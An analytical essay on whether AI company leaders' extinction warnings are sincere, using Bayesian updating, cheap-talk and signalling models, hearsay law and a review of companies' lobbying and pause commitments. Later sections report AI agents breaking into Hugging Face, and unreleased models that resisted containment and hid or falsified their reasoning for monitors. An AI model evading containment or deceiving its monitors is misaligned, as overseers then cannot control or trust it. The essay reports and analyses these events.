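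Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, finds this position absurd. He imagines Ford publishing a report which says that its F-150 trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist (Newport, *Dear AI Companies*). The comparison is partly fair, but it fails where the danger is shared. If Ford stops selling its trucks, its customers are safe from them whatever other carmakers do, whereas Anthropic's customers would still die with everyone else if Anthropic stopped and another company lost control of a superintelligence. Newport is right, though, that a company can use the existence of worse rivals to excuse almost anything, so a company that makes this excuse should also make serious efforts to bind its rivals.

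The New Republic criticizes Amodei on this point. The remedies he proposed in January 2026, including transparency laws, research into how models work and progressive taxation, were reasonable but did not look like the response of someone who expected civilization to be in danger within a year or two. By September he was asking for a slower pace, but Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down by itself. Both a sincere believer in the race and someone who had never believed in the danger would behave that way.

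Krueger thinks the leaders' real mistake is their fatalism. Training the largest models requires huge quantities of specialized chips and energy, so governments could stop the race by controlling access to both. If he is right, belief in the danger is a reason to campaign for those controls, not an excuse to build the technology.

### Telling the explanations apart

Much of the evidence in this argument fits every explanation. A company that keeps building AI may be greedy, or it may fear that someone worse will build it instead. A company that is always raising money is likely to issue its warnings close to a funding round, whatever its motive. A request for regulation could come from an executive who fears AI or from one who wants a monopoly, at least until someone specifies what the regulation would require.

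The early dates are more useful. Altman wrote his 2015 post before OpenAI or ChatGPT existed, so he could not have meant it to distract anyone from ChatGPT's harms or to burden OpenAI's rivals. He could still have been trying to recruit people, since he was about to help found a laboratory whose purpose was to make AI safe. The dates also do not show that he still believed in 2023 what he had written in 2015.

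Comparing what leaders tell different audiences also helps to judge their sincerity. Someone who uses doom to raise money should be most alarming in front of investors, but Anthropic was more restrained with them than Amodei was in his essays. Private remarks would be better evidence, because someone who invents a danger for the public has no reason to keep pretending among colleagues. Bloomberg reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down, which suggests sincerity, but OpenAI's chief executive has to assume that anything he tells staff will leak. Internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit would be stronger evidence. Even those could not refute Serazio, because a sincere warning can still advertise the product unintentionally.

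The timing of the 2026 warnings doesn't separate hype from belief, because the incentives and the dangers changed together. The louder warnings followed the summer's break-ins, which could have alarmed company leaders, but they also came while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares, which gave leaders a reason to hype their products. Once the shares are trading, leaders who own them will lose money if their warnings lower the price, so continued warnings will be stronger evidence of belief.

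## How much a warning from an interested speaker should count

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis stand to gain or lose from what the public believes about AI, and so do the executives who contradict them. Listeners may never learn the motive behind a particular speech, but they can still work out how much a suspected motive should reduce the weight they give the speech.

### Updating on a warning

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 30% chance, for example, is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is:

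new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk from AI is high, which is odds of about 0.43 to 1, and then hears an AI company warn of extinction. If the company would warn 80% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it is low, the ratio is 8. Multiplying 0.43 by 8 gives odds of about 3.4 to 1, so the listener should be about 77% confident that the risk is high.

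Now suppose the company has noticed that extinction warnings attract investors, so it would warn 50% of the time even if the risk were low. The ratio falls to 1.6, and belief rises only from 30% to about 41%. If the company would warn equally often either way, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 30%.

| Company | Message | Chance of message if risk is high | Chance of message if risk is low | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
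|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No motive to exaggerate | Warning | 80% | 10% | 8 | 77% |
| Some motive to exaggerate | Warning | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Warns whatever the risk | Warning | 80% | 80% | 1 | 30% |
| No motive to deny | Denial | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 9% |
| Profits from denial | Denial | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 26% |

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is over how often a company would warn if the danger were small. Both sides can accept that it would probably warn if the danger were real. A company might warn of a small danger to attract investors. Ryan Calo's essay in Undark suggested another reason, which is that officials who believe AI poses an existential risk may conclude that China must not develop it first, and so favor investment and light regulation. Each such benefit is a reason to raise the 10%.

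Even a very strong motive to warn only brings the listener's estimate of the risk back to 30%. To count the warning as evidence of safety, the listener would have to think that companies warn more often when the risk is low. That could be true, because a company with a deadly product might keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. But hardly any critics apply the same reasoning to Jensen Huang's reassurances, which they would then have to treat as a sign of danger.

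Several warnings are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, would raise belief from 30% to about 64%. But the heads of the leading laboratories have similar incentives, know one another and have read many of the same books, so the second and third warnings add much less than that. For the same reason, the 350 signatures on the 2023 statement amount to far fewer than 350 separate pieces of evidence.

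Denials deserve the same discount. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, CEO of the AI company Cohere, called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time", as Mollman (2023) reported in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*. Gomez may well have believed it, but Cohere sells language models to businesses and would rather its customers not think about extinction. If such a company would deny the risk 90% of the time when it is low and 75% of the time when it is high, its denial should lower a reader's belief that the risk is high only from 30% to 26%. A warning from the same company would raise that belief from 30% to about 52%, because it would be more surprising.

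### What cheap talk can convey

The Bayesian example treats a company's habits as fixed. In practice, a company chooses its words based on how it expects people to react, and people react knowing this. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in that situation through cheap talk, meaning statements the speaker can make without penalty, whether true or false.

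The simplest version of their model, which Wolitzky (2024) teaches in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, applies easily to AI. Let the true risk be a number *r* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely before the company speaks. The company knows *r* and the public does not. The public hears the company's message and chooses a level of concern, *a*. Its loss is (*a* − *r*)², so it wants its concern to match the risk. The company's loss is (*a* − *r* − *b*)², so it wants the public's concern to exceed the risk by *b*.

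The company cannot credibly report an exact number. If the public believed every figure, the company would add *b* to the truth. The public would learn to subtract *b*, the company would then add twice as much, and the figures would stop meaning anything. A vaguer message can survive, however. Suppose the company says only whether the risk is below or above some cutoff *c*. After "below", the public's best guess is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. After "above", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. For the company to have no reason to lie, it must be indifferent between the two messages when the risk is exactly *c*. At that point it wants a concern of *c* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two guesses:

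*c* + *b* = ½ [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2], which gives *c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The public's concern will be 0.15 if the company says "below 0.3" and 0.65 if it says "above 0.3". Suppose the true risk is 0.25. The company would like the public's concern to be 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below 0.3". A third message would work only if *b* were less than 1/12 (about 0.083). When *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the company can convey nothing.

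"Below 0.3" is more informative than "above 0.3" because it narrows the risk to less than a third of the scale instead of leaving more than two thirds open. A company that gains from alarm is therefore more informative when it reassures people than when it frightens them, and the reverse holds for a company that gains from calm. Precise figures don't help much. If listeners suspect that Amodei has a motive to exaggerate, they may learn little more from his 10% to 25% estimate than that he thinks the risk is serious.

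Crawford (2017), in *Modeling Strategic Communication*, illustrates the model with Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch during the internet bubble. The bank rated shares from 1 for "buy" to 5 for "sell", and Blodget never gave an internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. As shares in LifeMinders fell from $22.69 to between $3 and $5, he kept his favorable public rating but disparaged the stock in emails to colleagues. An investor who knew that Merrill Lynch wanted business from the companies it rated could have read a middling rating from Blodget as a bad one. Crawford adds that in laboratory versions of the game, speakers are more honest than the theory predicts and listeners believe them more than they should.

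The investor's correction works only for someone who knows the direction of the speaker's bias, which is much harder to determine for an AI company than for Blodget. OpenAI may want investors to think its models are immensely powerful, customers to think they are safe, and lawmakers to worry just enough to pass rules it can accept. The game-theory model also assumes that the company knows the true risk, and no company does. Finally, there is always a possible outcome, which game theorists call babbling, in which listeners ignore everything and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. This may happen if the public decides in advance that every warning is marketing, even if the company's interests are close to the public's.

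Both parties lose from the vagueness. With *b* = 0.1, the public's average squared error is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing and zero if the company could bind itself to tell the truth. Binding itself would also benefit the company, because in the model the public allows for the exaggeration, so the company gains nothing from it on average. A company with an honest warning therefore has a selfish reason to want outsiders to be able to verify it.

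Comparisons can be more credible than absolute claims. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take one at most. The seller wants a sale whatever the goods are worth, so the buyer learns nothing from praise for both. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer can raise the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. An AI leader who always gains from alarm might likewise be believable about which danger is worse, but only if the leader doesn't care which danger people focus on. A company that keeps its models private may prefer people to worry about misuse, because that fear does more damage to rivals whose models anyone can download.

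### When a warning costs something

A message that takes money or effort to send may be more believable, but only if it is harder to send for speakers whose claim is false, a condition people often forget. Spence (1973) illustrated this in *Job Market Signaling* with an example about education. Some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell which are which. It pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Education does not make anyone more productive in this example. Each unit costs the weaker applicants 1, in money and effort, and the stronger ones half as much.

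An applicant who skips the education gets 1. A weaker applicant who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than 1 if *y*\* is more than 1. A stronger applicant ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is less than 2. If the employer sets the requirement at 1.5, only the stronger applicants will meet it, and the employer can use the diploma to identify them. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer couldn't use the diploma to tell them apart.

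The harm that extinction warnings have done to Anthropic is therefore not enough to show that its chief executive is sincere, because angry officials and nervous customers would hurt a cynic's company just as much. But a sincere chief executive has another reason to speak, which is that the warning could help to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a warning costs a company $5 billion in lost business and brings in $3 billion of extra investment. A cynic would keep quiet, while a believer might speak anyway. If the extra investment were $6 billion, both would speak, and the warning would not be evidence of what either of them believed. The crucial question is whether the warnings lose money on balance, which nobody seems to have measured.

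Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic meets Spence's condition better than most speeches do, because leaving is easier for someone who thinks the work endangers everyone than for a colleague who thinks it harmless and enjoys it. The signal is imperfect because his post also brought him an enormous audience, and some people would give up a good job for that. A chief executive could send a similar signal by delaying a profitable model that was really ready to sell, since an executive who didn't believe the warnings would see only the lost revenue.

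*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, at the other. Anthropic's prospectus falls somewhere between the two, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. But investors who lose money are far more likely to complain that a company hid a risk than that it exaggerated one, so the threat of a lawsuit makes the prospectus a better guide to Anthropic's promises than to its warnings.

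### Statements against interest

American courts apply a related test to hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. They generally exclude hearsay, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for a statement against interest when the speaker is unavailable to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person "would have made [it] only if the person believed it to be true". In a criminal case, other circumstances must also support a statement that exposes the speaker to criminal liability.

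An extinction warning appears to be a statement against interest, since few companies want people to think their product could kill them, but according to the hype argument it is not one. Axios reported that people widely took Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing. The post deserves extra weight if it was a gaffe, because it then went against Anthropic's interest, but not if it was marketing. The legal test depends on how the statement would have looked to a reasonable person in the speaker's position when it was made, so a later rise or fall in the share price would not settle whether it was against interest.

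A long warning can also contain some statements that go against the speaker's interest and others that serve it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a confession like this in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car driven by Reginald Harris, who admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. The Court held that judges must test each remark separately, because a damaging admission does not make the remarks around it more reliable. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor observed that mixing falsehood with truth is one of the most effective ways to lie. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by three others, would have excluded all of Harris's remarks. She reasoned that because he had been caught with the cocaine, he had little hope of denying guilt, and his best option was to make his role look minor.

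The AI leaders' warnings need to be sorted in the same way. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was against the company's interest. It does not add credibility to his assurance that Anthropic is trying its best, which was not against that interest. The familiar claim that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway most resembles what Harris said about Williamson. It may be true, but it shifts blame to someone else, so it needs separate evidence. Ginsburg's point about denial also applies. After the break-ins of July 2026, a company could not easily have insisted that its models were under control, so admitting to some danger had become less damaging to its interests.

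An extinction warning also differs from a confession because it is a forecast. Unlike Harris, who knew whether there was cocaine in his car, Hubinger does not know whether AI will kill everyone in the next decade, so even complete sincerity would establish only that he believes it might. A forecast is closer to expert testimony, for which the federal rules set stricter requirements. The expert must have sufficient facts and apply a reliable method reliably, and may have to disclose the underlying facts under cross-examination. A p(doom) based on personal judgment would be unlikely to meet that standard, whether the figure was 10% or close to zero.

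### Motives and arguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the debate about motives is mostly beside the point. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the book's website, they accept that executives may exploit talk of danger to promote their products. They also accuse executives of being two-faced, citing Altman's silence about extinction when he addressed Congress in 2023. But they argue that none of this affects how a machine smarter than people would behave, so whether warnings are profitable doesn't show whether the danger is real.

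Yudkowsky and Soares, like David Krueger, point out that the first warnings came from people with no company to promote. They say they told Altman and Elon Musk before OpenAI was founded that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also cite Lina Khan, who in 2023, while chairing the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15% and called herself an optimist. Yudkowsky and Soares have interests too, since they have a book to sell and have spent much of their careers defending its thesis. By their own reasoning, readers should be careful about taking their word for it but should still consider the argument.

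Under Bayes' rule, a warning is evidence because the speaker may know something the listener does not. If a fire extinguisher salesman shouts that the kitchen is on fire, his commission is a reason to doubt him only until someone looks in the kitchen. Similarly, a listener who has examined the same evidence as Amodei, and can judge it as well as he can, learns little more from his worry.

But most people cannot fully check these warnings for themselves. Anyone can read the argument that an AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and can check whether each step follows from the last. It is much harder to judge whether experiments on today's models are a good guide to superintelligence, and specialists disagree about it. Most voters and many legislators will have to rely partly on experts, and they have good reason to give extra weight to those without shares or salaries at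 stake. Even independent experts get some of their information from the companies, though, so their agreement with a company may not be separate confirmation.

A speaker's motive matters most when outsiders can't check the facts. Amodei's claim that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors is about work inside AI companies, so outsiders can't confirm it by reasoning alone. Nor can they confirm dangerous behavior in an unreleased model that way. The break-in at Hugging Face was different because the victim could examine its own servers.

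Outsiders must sometimes act before anyone can check such claims. They may not need to determine the speaker's motives first, because how much they discount the warning matters only if it changes what they would do. Someone who would require outside inspection of AI companies at a 20% chance of high risk should require it whether the warning leaves their estimate at 77%, 41% or 30%. But someone who would support a costly halt to development only above 50% has to decide how far to trust the speaker.

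## Whether the companies act as their warnings imply

A leader who believes an extinction warning should sometimes be willing to lose money over it. Amodei himself asked for "more people willing to go against their interest" in the podcast interview that Lichtenberg reported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all had the chance to go against theirs, when lawmakers proposed rules that would bind them and when they had a valuable model ready to sell.

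### Positions on binding rules

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was the first big American test of whether the companies would act as their warnings imply. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court for catastrophes such as mass deaths. OpenAI opposed the bill, although Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 to license companies like his. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the federal government.

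Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked Wiener for amendments, including one to narrow the state's power to punish a company before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that the threat of liability would push companies to find out. This argument is sensible for ordinary accidents but strange from a company that fears extinction, since no court could impose a penalty afterward. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that, although he was not certain, the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but Newsom vetoed it.

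| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Objected |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Endorsed | Trade groups it belongs to criticized the bill |
| Federal override of state AI laws, 2025 | Requested it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state rules | Requested it |
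| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed, with public reservations |

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is much milder than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version when regulation was very unpopular. Anthropic took a real political risk, but the law itself put it at little disadvantage, because it already published a safety plan and its rivals would have to do the same.

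New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials the year before that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. By 2025 all three companies had signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act.

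OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's reported spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. But lobbying disclosures list the bills that lobbyists discussed, not which side they took, so letters and testimony are better evidence of the companies' positions.

The contrast between words and conduct is sharpest at OpenAI. In September 2026, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. The same week, Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. Bores said technology companies had long argued one thing in public while paying lobbyists to argue the opposite. OpenAI can withdraw a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and a company that thinks nobody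 has solved alignment should want its rivals to face audits too, though it might reasonably object to the details of a particular bill.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico revealed a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. A federal judge would decide whether to halt the model, and the bill would override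 some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, according to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026).

The threshold of fifty casualties is far below the extinction a company warns about, but the requirement that the danger be "imminent" is strict. Even if a judge fully accepted Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction, it would be hard to show that any one model made the danger imminent, and by the time someone could prove it, a court order might be too late.

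Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded. He granted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but thought the opening offer showed what Anthropic was prepared to accept.

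Anthropic soon said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation that went much further, with testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and outside evaluators inside every frontier company. The outline fits his warnings better than the draft did, but he published it after the leak had embarrassed the company, and an outline commits Anthropic to less than a bill would. The draft contradicts Amodei's June 2025 op-ed against the ten-year ban on state rules less directly than it might seem, because he had objected to removing state laws with no federal standard to replace them, and the draft did offer a standard, though a weak one.

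### Promises to pause

Anthropic had once promised more than any law required. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to stricter safeguards before going further if a model could do certain dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

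The promise seems to have had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says the promise drove the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, part of a set of safeguards it activated in May 2025. But on 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer committed it to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but nobody gains by acting alone. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

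In an accompanying post, Anthropic gave further reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Politics in Washington had turned against regulation. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to put some future safeguards in place alone. The research organization RAND, for example, had described security that could stop the most capable government hackers, and said that nobody could achieve it yet.

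The ambiguity is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but the difficulty of the safeguards is a much worse reason to drop the pause. A promise to stop until a model is safe matters only when making it safe is hard, so the promise offers little protection if a company abandons it for that reason.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than most people thought. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second version of the policy extended this to any case where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since it would then have to add expensive safeguards or halt. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first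 but came to think that honesty about its limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed its new public risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

That defense works for the new policy but not for how Anthropic had presented the old one. Williams and Freund say the company let people believe the pause was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

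In April 2025 OpenAI also added a clause saying it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind has said its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Yet at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all three companies had agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honoring the commitments.

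OpenAI's best-known broken promise was its July 2023 pledge to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. But Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. The pause is better evidence that OpenAI believes its warnings than a promise to pause would be, although a company might have paused to fix the problem after such an accident whatever it believed about extinction.

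### Models the companies held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a fairly coherent page of text. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a much smaller version first, then larger ones in stages, and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei was OpenAI's research director at the time.

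Some researchers accused OpenAI of delaying GPT-2's release for publicity. GPT-2 is harmless by today's standards, but OpenAI could not be sure of that in advance, so its harmlessness does not show that the company was insincere. The delay is also not much evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and gave up almost nothing by waiting.

Anthropic had far more to lose in April 2026, when it announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software. Amodei has since listed the delay among the decisions that cost Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

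A skeptic could answer that refusing to sell a model is a good way to advertise it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, checked the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic therefore had not invented the danger, but an outsider who concluded from its announcement that Mythos had transformed every part of hacking would have gone beyond the evidence. On 9 June, after a delay of about two months, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

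Both delays were meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model. Keeping a model private does much less to stop the model itself from escaping control, since its developer may still run it on real tasks. Mills (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the models responsible for the Hugging Face break-in were unreleased.

Mills's 24 November report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, those models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer grasped how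 serious the risks were, and staff who understood the consequences of release feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson cited delays to the first stage of a recent model's training, which had allowed time for more security work.

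Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell how senior they are or how many have seen the tests themselves. But the employees had little to gain from speaking to a reporter in secret, and neither company denied in its quoted reply that the models were hard to control. If the sources are right, the companies' private fears match their public warnings quite well. The report also makes their conduct look worse, because a company that cannot contain a model in tests is taking a risk whenever it uses that model for its own research.

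### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus is another check on its leaders' speeches. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who sue over a material false statement or omission in a prospectus do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Courts have also allowed suits over risk warnings that described a problem as only possible when it had already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a security flaw that had exposed users' data.

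| Subject | Speeches and posts | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: over 10% within ten years | AI "could" pose existential risks, and some staff share the concern |
| Alignment | Hubinger: no plan yet for superintelligence | Models are getting better at evading some safety techniques |
| Self-improvement | Amodei: pursue it "very carefully, if at all" | Necessary to keep up with rivals, on Mowshowitz's reading |
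| Slowing down | Amodei: "We must slow the pace" | Only with the rest of the industry, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The prospectus is milder about extinction than the speeches, but it explains more about how Anthropic could lose control of its own work. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. In passages quoted by Nolan, Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. It also warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" because the models have become better at concealing their objectives. These specific statements about present work suggest that the company's alarm is not limited to essays and podcasts.

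The law requires the warnings, so Anthropic loses little by issuing them. A plain promise to give up profit for safety would be more revealing. It would put off some investors, and those who bought shares anyway could hardly complain when the company kept it. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic instead played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which fits poorly with what its spokesperson told Mills a month later.

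Anthropic's leaders also won't be able to blame impatient shareholders if they race ahead. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission.

Alphabet has been selling shares to the public for two decades, and its warnings have been much milder. In its annual report for 2018, it told investors that AI could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges" that might hurt its brands and revenue. Hassabis signed the statement on extinction about four years later.

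### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Amodei had signed the same nonprofit's 2023 statement on extinction. The new statement accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy for warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says the company uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

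The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). That breadth makes the statement harder to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But some signers have something to gain. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor.

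The accusation about racing is well founded, given what Anthropic told its investors, and the draft bill supports the one about lobbying. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, because Anthropic published a long explanation the day it took effect. The statement singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic sells itself as the safety company, so it mostly accuses Anthropic of false advertising. It does not claim that OpenAI or Google DeepMind is safer.

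Amodei had answered many of the same points a month earlier, in a public exchange with the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin listed nine actions he found hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warnings. They included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the end of the pause commitment, and a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back. Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business and said they predated his call to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the draft bill better.

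He also listed costly decisions of his own, including strong biological safeguards, a refusal to sell to Chinese-based companies, and the dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. These are real sacrifices, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind would struggle to produce as long a list. But most of them concern misuse and national security, so they are weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would give up its position at the front of the race to avoid losing control of AI.

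Less than two weeks after the statement, Amodei defended that position. He argued that a leading company can get its rivals to adopt safer practices, because they copy whatever attracts recruits and customers. He said Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

### Refusing to slow down alone

Someone can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. People who campaign for higher taxes rarely send the government extra money, and few people call them frauds, because one person's payment would accomplish almost nothing. Hassabis similarly told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

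The defense depends on whether the risk rises or falls when one company slows down alone. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if two leading companies race and 10% if both slow down. If one slows down alone and the risk rises to 22%, because the less careful company takes the lead, a company that cares only about safety will keep racing while it campaigns for a rule to bind them both. If the risk instead falls to 17%, because the other company faces less competition and the whole field moves more slowly, the same company should slow down alone, and if it refuses, it must have another motive, such as money. In its February policy, Anthropic assumes a result like 22%. Amodei's concession that leading accelerates the field is a reason to take a result like 17% seriously.

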